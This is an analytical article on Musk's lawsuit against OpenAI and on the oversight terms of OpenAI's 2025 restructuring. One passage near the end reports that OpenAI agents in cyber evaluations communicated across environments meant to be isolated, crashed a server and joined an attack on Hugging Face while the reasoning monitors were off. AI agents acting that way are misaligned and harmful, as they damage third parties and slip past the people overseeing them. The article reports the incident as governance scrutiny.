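Musk's case went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Nine jurors heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses. On 18 May they took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether his gifts had created a charitable trust or, if so, whether OpenAI had breached it.

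### The remaining claims and what Musk wanted

Only three of the 26 claims in Musk's November 2024 complaint reached the jury. In them, he accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of aiding the breach. His fraud and constructive fraud claims had survived summary judgment in January, but Gonzalez Rogers dropped them at his request on the Friday before the trial, Fortune (2026) reported.

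Musk's lawyers said they dropped the fraud claims to focus on the claims most relevant to holding OpenAI to its charitable mission. The fraud claims had also lost much of their financial value. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) explains that Musk was no longer seeking compensation for his own losses, and that the judge had ruled he could not get punitive damages without it.

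In January Musk had asked only that the OpenAI nonprofit pay him its "wrongful gains". His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, multiplied the current value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk's contributions. His highest estimate for OpenAI was about $109 billion, almost 2,900 times the $38 million Musk had given. The request was awkward because Musk accused OpenAI of looting a charity, and that same charity would have had to pay him. OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at roughly $200 billion, so Musk could have received more than half of it.

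On 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his request. He now wanted the court to:

- return all "ill-gotten gains", including Microsoft's, to the nonprofit
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman as officers
- order OpenAI to keep its original commitments, with the court able to police future product releases, fundraising and corporate deals
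- undo the October 2025 restructuring

Gonzalez Rogers was concerned that Musk would use the trial to enrich himself. According to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026), Musk promised not to seek an award for himself, xAI or any fund he controlled.

OpenAI (2026) objected to all of these remedies in a filing on 10 April. It argued that a claim for money to go to the nonprofit belongs to the nonprofit, and that the judge had already ruled Musk could not sue on its behalf. California law lets only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's director. OpenAI also argued that supervising its future decisions would have no end date and would displace the attorneys general, who had approved the 2025 restructuring. Musk had not tried to stop that restructuring when OpenAI disclosed its final form in September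 2025. His own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings.

The objection about who owned the claim seems weaker for the charitable trust than for unjust enrichment, because someone who sues to enforce a trust ordinarily asks for the property to be returned to the trust. OpenAI had a stronger argument about the restructuring, because Musk had waited more than five months after it closed, and by then the lawyers had prepared for a trial about something else.

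### The dispute over the nonprofit promise

In opening statements, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" with Microsoft's help. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, replied that they were in court because Musk "didn't get his way with OpenAI" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Musk's best evidence that his earliest gifts came with a condition was a 2015 text exchange, described in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk answered, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical," and said he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit focused on developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

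These messages help Musk's case more than his September 2017 email does, because he sent his text before he gave any money. They show that governance mattered to his decision. But he did not say which direction would be wrong, and Altman described the organisation he planned to create without promising it would never change.

Altman and OpenAI denied that anyone had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. Their lawyers argued that Musk had supported a for-profit subsidiary in 2017, as long as he controlled it. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not think AGI should be "under the control of any one person", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He also said Musk had "abandoned us" and had not kept his promises.

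Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. He pointed to the insiders' gains. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion, and Altman owned more than $1.65 billion of shares in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras, which had since signed large deals with OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers answered that its nonprofit had become one of the best-funded charities in the world. That is a good answer to the accusation that insiders had emptied the charity, but a weaker one to a donor who gave money for open-source research, if that condition was binding.

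Microsoft argued that it was not involved when OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary. It also said that it had looked into OpenAI carefully before investing and found no special conditions on Musk's gifts.

Both sides focused their closing arguments on credibility. Molo said the defendants could not win if the jurors didn't believe Altman. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). She overstated her case, since the 2015 texts and the 2017 email gave him some support.

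OpenAI also raised two related defences that the jury never considered. The first was "unclean hands", which can defeat a claim if the person suing has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI accused Musk of trying to hire away its employees for a rival AI business. The second, laches, concerned the harm allegedly caused by Musk's delay in suing.

Jurors heard little about whether OpenAI had developed AI safely, even though Musk claimed that safety was part of the purpose of his gifts. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped the lawyers from arguing about AI safety and refused to let them answer jurors' questions about it. She told them that a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

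### Counting the years

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, according to the jury instructions described in Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*. Both periods began when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. He filed his federal suit against OpenAI on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 for the trust claim and 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment. His claim against Microsoft, filed on 14 November 2024, also had a three-year limit, so its cut-off was 14 November 2021.

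If Musk should have discovered a claim before its cut-off date, he sued too late, however strong the claim was. For each event, the table shows what his deadline to sue OpenAI would have been if the limitations period had started then.

| Event | Deadline for the trust claim | Deadline for unjust enrichment | Was the August 2024 suit in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk suspects he is being "swindled", 2017 | 2020 | 2019 | No |
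| Altman sends him draft terms for OpenAI LP, 31 August 2018 | 31 August 2021 | 31 August 2020 | No |
| OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, 11 March 2019 | 11 March 2022 | 11 March 2021 | No |
| Musk criticises the GPT-3 licence, September 2020 | September 2023 | September 2022 | No |
| Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion, January 2023 | January 2026 | January 2025 | Yes, for both claims |

Musk's 2017 suspicion is a poor starting point for the limitations period because OpenAI had not yet created a for-profit company he could sue over. He learned of a plan from the 2018 term sheet, but OpenAI might still have abandoned it. The announcement of OpenAI LP was the first event that could plausibly have started the period, since OpenAI was now openly offering investors a return. But Altman's draft of the announcement had played down profits, and there was no evidence that he told Musk how much the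 nonprofit had transferred.

Musk's remarks about the GPT-3 licence in September 2020 were much more damaging. He called the licence the opposite of open and wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He was publicly complaining about something very close to a breach of the terms he later claimed for his gifts, almost 11 months before the cut-off for his trust claim. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly returned to the "captured" remark. If the limitation period began with that remark, even the state lawsuit that Musk filed and withdrew in 2024 came about five months too late.

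Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment. He said he discovered it in late 2022, around the time of the deal. He said Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 had not seemed like a problem, and Molo called the third "a horse of a different color".

The terms set out in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* give this argument some support. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, and up to $12 billion on the $2 billion it invested in 2021. The cap on its $10 billion investment in 2023 started at $60 billion, or six times its money, which was the same multiple as in 2021 and much lower than in 2019. But from January 2025 that cap would grow by 20% a year. After ten increases it would exceed $370 billion, so it may never limit Microsoft's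 return. Microsoft also received broader rights to OpenAI's technology.

The 2023 deal therefore did change OpenAI's bargain with investors, but Musk also had to persuade the jury that what he had learned earlier gave him no good reason to think he had a claim. OpenAI replied that it had created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and had spent his donations years before he sued.

The date of discovery was decisive because OpenAI changed gradually. If a charity sells its only building and gives the money to its directors, the act has a clear date. OpenAI's change had no such clear date, because it created a subsidiary, transferred its staff and technology, licensed a model exclusively and then raised more money on new terms. A donor who sued in 2019 would have faced the argument that the suit was premature, since the nonprofit was still in control and had capped investors' returns. If he waited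 until 2023 to be sure, he would face the argument that he should have sued in 2019.

A difference of months could also have changed which claims were in time. If the jury had found that Musk discovered the breach in December 2021, his trust claim would have been in time but his unjust enrichment claim would have been too late.

OpenAI and Microsoft argued both that Musk had known about his claims for years and that he had never had a valid one. These positions are compatible, since a deadline applies to weak claims too. But the more the companies emphasised how obvious OpenAI's transformation had been by 2020, the more they risked suggesting that it had abandoned its original purpose.

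### What the jury and the judge decided

Before the trial, OpenAI had asked Gonzalez Rogers to reject the claims as too late. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), she refused twice because the two sides disagreed about the facts, and left the question to the jury. The jury was advisory, so she did not have to follow its verdict, though she had said she probably would. She planned to decide any remedies herself.

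According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the jurors found that the statute of limitations barred both the trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim. Under the verdict form's instructions, they then had to skip all other questions, including whether Musk had proved his claims, whether Microsoft had helped, and the defences of laches and unclean hands.

The verdict interrupted a hearing on remedies, about an hour into Wazzan's testimony. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict immediately, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft because it depended on the trust claim.

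The jurors did not have to say on the form which event started the limitations period, or whether Musk knew about the alleged breach or only should have known. FindLaw therefore goes too far in stating that the jury concluded he knew before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. The jurors may have relied on the 2019 announcement or the 2020 remarks, and different jurors may have relied on different events.

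The verdict also left the judge's earlier ruling on standing in place. Another donor could cite her view that someone in Musk's position can sue to enforce a charitable trust, though other courts don't have to follow it. The verdict doesn't bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case.

### Whether the deadline rewards concealment

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". He wrote on X that it gave people "a free license to loot charities" if they could keep the looting quiet for a few years, according to *Musk loses OpenAI court battle after jury finds he waited too long*.

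The time limit for suing starts when the person suing knew or should have known about the claim, so a charity that truly hides a breach from its donors does not benefit from the delay. The jury must have thought that Musk knew enough, or could have found out.

A narrower version of his complaint is more persuasive. A charity can reveal enough to start the limitations period without revealing enough for a donor to understand what has happened. Musk had this kind of partial knowledge of OpenAI LP in 2019. A less wealthy donor might also hesitate to spend millions of dollars on a lawsuit while the charity still assures everyone that its mission comes first. A strict view of what donors should have known would push them to sue at the first worrying sign, which would be expensive for charities that have done nothing wrong.

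Unlike a typical donor, though, Musk had helped found OpenAI, had advisers who followed its plans, and could easily afford to investigate. He launched xAI, a for-profit competitor, in 2023, well before he sued. Savitt told reporters that the verdict was "a substantive one" and that Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor.

The timing makes that suspicion reasonable, but the jury did not have to decide why Musk sued, because a person's motive for suing does not determine whether the claim is on time. Lawsuits have deadlines because memories fade and people plan on the assumption that past decisions will stand. By August 2024 investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI's for-profit business, and undoing the early decisions would have affected many people who had nothing to do with Musk's gifts.

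### The appeal and the unresolved claims

Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports only this announcement, although its headline suggests he had already appealed. As of early December 2026, the press appears not to have reported a filing, though Musk could have filed without press coverage.

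Musk may also have had to wait to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers had divided the lawsuit into two phases in April 2025, and the trial covered only claims from the first. In federal court, a party normally cannot appeal until the judge has resolved every claim, unless the judge permits an earlier appeal. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported that Molo intended to ask for this permission. The second-phase claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk were unresolved when the trial ended, and no outcome for either appears to have been reported since.

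An appeal would be difficult because Musk lost on a question of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the judge herself suggested this. The jury was advisory, and Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would therefore review Gonzalez Rogers's own decision, but appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. Musk would probably have a better chance if he could show that she misstated the law on when the limitations period starts. Even then, he would most likely win only another chance to prove that the trust existed and that OpenAI had breached it.

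Two other lawsuits against OpenAI are easy to confuse with this one, but neither concerns its founding promises. In July 2026 xAI appealed the dismissal of its trade-secret case to the Ninth Circuit. Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over an alleged plan with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news article from 26 November, reports that Apple settled in September and that a Fort Worth jury will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027.

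## The attorneys general and OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

While Musk's case was heading for trial, the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated with OpenAI over the restructuring that he later asked the court to undo. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose it, after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and to stop a model's release on safety grounds, but it gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps.

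### What the two officials had that Musk lacked

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit public benefit corporation (PBC). According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis to analyse the deal, and coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, a PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

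Jennings and Bonta did not have to prove that a donor had attached conditions to a gift, because supervising charities is part of their job. They also acted before the deal closed, whereas Musk asked the court to reverse it more than five months after it closed. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) states that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's existing structure, and that the investments it did secure depended on changing that structure soon. Even a slow lawsuit might have cost OpenAI that money, so the officials could put pressure on the company without winning one.

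### The campaign against the December plan

Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets in February 2025. About a week later, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI was thinking of giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a hostile takeover. The shares through which the nonprofit now controls the company may therefore have started partly as a defence against Musk. His bid also made the price of the restructuring harder to defend, because the press had reported in January that the nonprofit might receive a stake worth about $30 billion, less than a third of his offer. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Musk wanted to buy control and the nonprofit would have received a minority stake.

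On 9 April a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring, have the nonprofit's charitable assets properly valued and give those assets to charities fully independent of OpenAI. Eight days later, former employees and legal experts published Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which relied on the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. The signatories quoted Greg Brockman: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." On this reading, OpenAI could not justify a new structure just by showing that it would help OpenAI build AGI first.

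OpenAI answered that it could influence AGI only if it stayed at the frontier, and that doing so took more capital than its old structure could attract. Both sides could be right about this and still disagree about how much control the nonprofit should give up to raise the money.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI also credits discussions with civic leaders, and it had its own reason to want a nonprofit that could block a takeover. How much each factor contributed is unclear.

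The reversal did not satisfy the campaigners. A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued in a follow-up letter that choosing a PBC's directors does not change what those directors owe. If a director appointed by the nonprofit weighed the mission against shareholders' interests and decided to launch a risky but profitable model, the nonprofit could dismiss him, but his replacement would have the same duty to balance and might reach the same decision. The signatories therefore wanted the PBC's certificate to put the mission and the Charter above every other interest, and the nonprofit to have the power to dismiss directors and executives or, failing that, some equally strong means of enforcement. They overstated one part of this argument, because Delaware law gives a PBC's directors ample room to favour the mission. The nonprofit could have looked for directors who would do so, but nothing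 would have compelled them to continue, and the attorneys general would have had no direct authority over them.

OpenAI's lawyers replied to the April petition on 15 May. They wrote that it was "just not true" that the nonprofit was contemplating a conversion, and rejected the claim that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control. By then they were right, but the petitioners had been describing the December plan, which OpenAI changed only after the petition was filed. The lawyers also denied that the charity had lost anything in 2019 by transferring assets to its for-profit subsidiary. They wrote that it had received a stake of equal value in return, based on an independent valuation. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company behind the Firefox browser. But Mozilla's foundation owns that company outright, so it does not have to weigh its purpose against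 the claims of outside investors.

The reply also helps show what the attorneys general added later. OpenAI had already promised in it that the nonprofit would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time and would have to consent to a change of mission. But OpenAI said those directors would balance the mission against other interests, with no exception for safety. The terms it accepted in October included that exception.

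### Three designs for the same company

The table compares the plans. Its details of the December plan come mostly from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), because OpenAI left much of that plan unspecified.

| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan | Structure completed on 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's role | Charitable work, with no control of the business | Control of the PBC | Control through Class N stock, plus approval rights on safety and security |
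| Who appoints the PBC's directors | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | The nonprofit | The nonprofit; a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove some of them |
| The nonprofit's equity | No official figure; reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | A large stake, with no figure | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Cap on investors' returns | Not mentioned | Removed | Removed |
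| Mission and profit | At best, directors balance them | Directors balance them | Mission only on safety and security; otherwise directors balance them |
| Attorneys general's hold on the business | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's powers | Through the nonprofit's powers and the restructuring agreements |

When the deal closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the PBC, and employees, former employees and other investors held 47%. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and that OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

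The nonprofit's largest financial concession was agreeing to end the caps on investors' and employees' returns. Under the old structure, it had a small direct stake, reportedly about 2%, and a right to everything left over once investors and employees had received their maximum returns. An OpenAI representative put that maximum at more than $250 billion. The following comparison assumes it was exactly $250 billion and excludes the nonprofit's small stake and the new warrant. If OpenAI eventually paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion under the old rules and would receive $78 billion with its new 26% share. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $750 billion under the old rules but would receive only $260 billion under the new ones. The two rules give the same result at a payout of about $338 billion.

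The actual break-even point was probably higher because some of the caps were due to grow over time, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to calculate it. Still, the example shows that the nonprofit, and through it the public, now does better if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if AGI turns out to be as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a journalist's analysis from the day of the deal, says the regulators let the company "kill its profit caps".

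The warrant, a right to receive more shares later, recovers part of this. The nonprofit gets shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more the further the price exceeds that level. OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution might serve the public better.

Critics also question whether 26% was a fair price. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, assert that no independent appraiser confirmed that it was. They are members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations that campaigned against the restructuring. Their claim seems too strong, since Jennings had Moelis analyse the deal and the nonprofit's board also took independent financial advice. Still, Jennings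 did not say in her announcement what Moelis concluded about the price, so the public has little way to check whether it was fair.

### What the memorandum requires

OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection a day later with nearly all the same commitments. About a third of the memorandum's 28 clauses determine how much control the nonprofit has.

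As long as the nonprofit holds its Class N stock, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, or weaken that stock's rights. With some exceptions, it also needs approval to let holders of other shares vote for directors. But the memorandum lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock, which would end its control.

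Under the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit held 26% of the shares, so removing a director against its wishes would have required the votes of about nine in ten of the remaining shares. The attempt would have failed if Microsoft had opposed it too. The nonprofit would also have chosen the replacements. Removal would become easier if the nonprofit sold its ordinary shares or new investors diluted them.

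The PBC's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's. The memorandum fixes the nonprofit's mission only "as of the Recapitalization" and does not expressly require notice if the nonprofit later changes it. This omission probably matters little in practice, because the nonprofit would have to change the PBC's mission too to keep them identical, and that change does require notice.

On "safety and security issues", the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This goes well beyond the balancing that ordinary PBC law requires. It also gives the campaigners part of what they had asked for in May, which was for the mission to come first in every decision, including those about lobbying.

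The rule also applies to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The committee's chair may not be a director of the PBC, but he can observe the PBC's meetings and receives the same information as the PBC's directors. The first chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

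The nonprofit can also demand free use of the PBC staff, research and computing tools it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, so on paper the committee should have enough help.

The nonprofit must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
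- an amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense, but he cannot veto it. If he objects, he has a few weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court, a short time for a transaction that may involve hundreds of billions of dollars. The list does not explicitly include surrendering the Class N stock, although that would presumably count as a change of control.

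The memorandum does not restore OpenAI's early promise of openness. The PBC must publish the Charter and report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, but it has no duty to publish models, weights or research. The clause on access to advanced research concerns only the nonprofit and requires any arrangement to preserve the value of the intellectual property. The Safety and Security Committee can stop a release but has no stated power to order one.

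### Who would enforce it

Bonta and his successors have a much better document to rely on than Musk, who had emails and texts. The attorney general's agreement with OpenAI has numbered clauses, and OpenAI's deputy general counsel signed it. OpenAI has accepted the jurisdiction of the Superior Court in San Francisco and cannot end the agreement without his written consent. Some clauses have dates, so he can tell when OpenAI has broken them, whereas Musk lost after a dispute about when a gradual change had become a breach.

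The attorney general also kept the right to reconsider. He relied on information from OpenAI when he agreed not to object, and he agreed on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. If OpenAI turned out to have misled him, he could argue that his agreement no longer held. But the memorandum sets no fines or other penalties, so he would have to ask a judge for a remedy.

Enforcement of the memorandum still depends on Bonta's willingness to act, because neither the campaigners nor OpenAI's employees can enforce it. An attorney general might hesitate to sue a company that, according to the memorandum, brings California thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of economic benefit a year. Jennings has her own agreement and could act if Bonta did not. After the deal she told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

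The overlap between the boards is a more serious weakness. When the restructuring closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the PBC's directors means little if its own directors would have to dismiss themselves. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", which has some merit, since a separate board could easily lose track of what the company was doing. The memorandum requires yearly training on the different duties of the two roles, which the PBC's own compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

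The overlap would matter most if the directors again lost confidence in Sam Altman. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's directors was enough to remove him. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, found that dismissing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors. OpenAI had eight such directors from July 2026, so dismissal would take six votes. The nonprofit could first replace the directors who refused to dismiss him, but most of the people voting on their replacement would be those same directors and their colleagues.

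The memorandum does not define "safety and security," which adds to the uncertainty. The phrase clearly covers launching a model before its safety tests are finished and clearly excludes cutting the price of a subscription, but a military contract or a decision to lobby against a safety law could be classified either way. Whoever classifies a decision as commercial can allow shareholders' interests to be considered in it. The memorandum includes whatever the Safety and Security Committee decides, but what the committee may decide is set out partly in a board resolution from September 2024 and partly in the contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, neither of which OpenAI had published by September 2026.

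### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance with each of the 20 main commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, including the nonprofit's Class N control and the publication of the Charter. It presumed compliance on eight others because the relevant meetings, contracts and policies were private. It listed three as possible breaches, found partial compliance on one, and could not judge another. The deadlines for the remaining two had not passed. The reviewers are critics of the restructuring, so their doubts are not proof of a breach, but the number of presumptions shows that outsiders can check little of OpenAI's compliance.

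The best evidence that the system works is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. He said the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, in addition to the delays caused by its requests for more data. It would have been much more worrying if the committee had never used its power. Kolter did not publicly give enough detail to show how serious the problems were, or whether the delays hurt OpenAI much.

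The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 that agents (models carrying out tasks on their own) were exchanging messages between test environments that were supposed to be separate. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. Around 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and the monitors that read models' reasoning had not been running on those evaluations.

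These were decisions about safety and security, so the directors should have considered only the mission. The committee's authority covers developing models as well as releasing them, so it could have intervened. But it can only act on what it knows, and by September OpenAI had not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI did say the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

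Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking, and by September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". His description is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives the nonprofit the final say on safety. If the committee lacks staff, the nonprofit has presumably not asked for them, since under the memorandum the PBC could not refuse a reasonable request.

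OpenAI also committed that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The two directors it added in July 2026 joined both boards, so neither met this commitment. On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

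In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify. An appointee who has stated these concerns publicly is unlikely to approve releases as a formality.

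It is debatable whether Christiano's appointment met the exact terms. The California memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the PBC's board, and appointing a newcomer does not count. If it refers to the deadline, Christiano qualifies. Delaware's version requires only that two directors serve exclusively on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' assessment published a year after the deal, treats the requirement as barely met.

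Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors now sit on both boards. Moving an existing director instead would have reduced the overlap to eight. The two independent directors, Kolter and Christiano, could still be important in a crisis. If the nonprofit acts by simple majority, they would need only four of the other nine votes to replace PBC directors who were resisting them.

The directors' outside interests are another problem. The PBC's board must have a majority of independent directors, but the board decides who is independent. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major customer. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company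 Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, when Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally owned Cerebras shares. None of this shows that a director voted improperly, but a director whose company depends on OpenAI may be reluctant to hold back its best product.

In September, OpenAI's first annual report on the mission was nearly due but still unpublished. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what counts as safety and security, what the committee had done about the Hugging Face incident, and how the company would carry out the Charter's promise to assist a rival.

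By July 2026, Bonta's office had confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI that it had an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, and in September it announced that it was investigating the Hugging Face incident. An investigation can end without action, but the office, unlike donors and campaigners, can question OpenAI's executives at the quarterly meetings that the memorandum provides for.

### Class N control after a stock-market listing

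OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the first formal step toward selling shares to the public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had not decided on the timing. In August its chief financial officer told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. The July board appointments also suited a company preparing to list. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that the new directors were the bank chief executives David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY.

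A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's right to appoint directors comes from its Class N stock, which is separate from its ordinary shares, so selling ordinary shares to the public would not affect that right. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. This is an advantage for the mission, but they present it as a risk that investors should know about. Their coalition asked the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed it.

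The registration statement was confidential, so the public could not see whether OpenAI planned to change the share structure. Any amendment that reduced the Class N rights would need the nonprofit's approval and 21 days' notice to the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain called for OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive. The committee's rights deserve particular attention because they are in a private contract that investors and the public have not seen.

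New investment also reduces the nonprofit's ordinary stake. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If it issued new shares for all of that money, the nonprofit's holding fell from 26% to about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion. To remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes, other shareholders would then need about 86% of the shares it doesn't hold, down from 90%. Scattered public shareholders would still find that threshold hard to reach.

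The bigger change would be that using the nonprofit's powers could visibly reduce its own wealth. If the committee halted a major release and OpenAI's share price fell by 10%, the nonprofit's stake would lose about $19 billion, many times the $1 billion or more it planned to spend in the year from March 2026. The loss would be public within hours. The committee's members are supposed to ignore it, since the ban on considering stockholders' financial interests has no exception for the nonprofit's own shares. But they would find it harder to ignore than an investor's loss, because they would know the money was meant for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

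If the PBC went public, shareholders who together held only $2 million of its stock could sue over how its directors balanced the mission against profit. Most would probably complain that the directors had given profit too little weight. If the case concerned a halted release, the directors could answer that the certificate barred them from considering profit at all, and a judge might then have to decide what "safety and security" means.

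## Anthropic: a benefit corporation, a trust and a safety policy the company can rewrite

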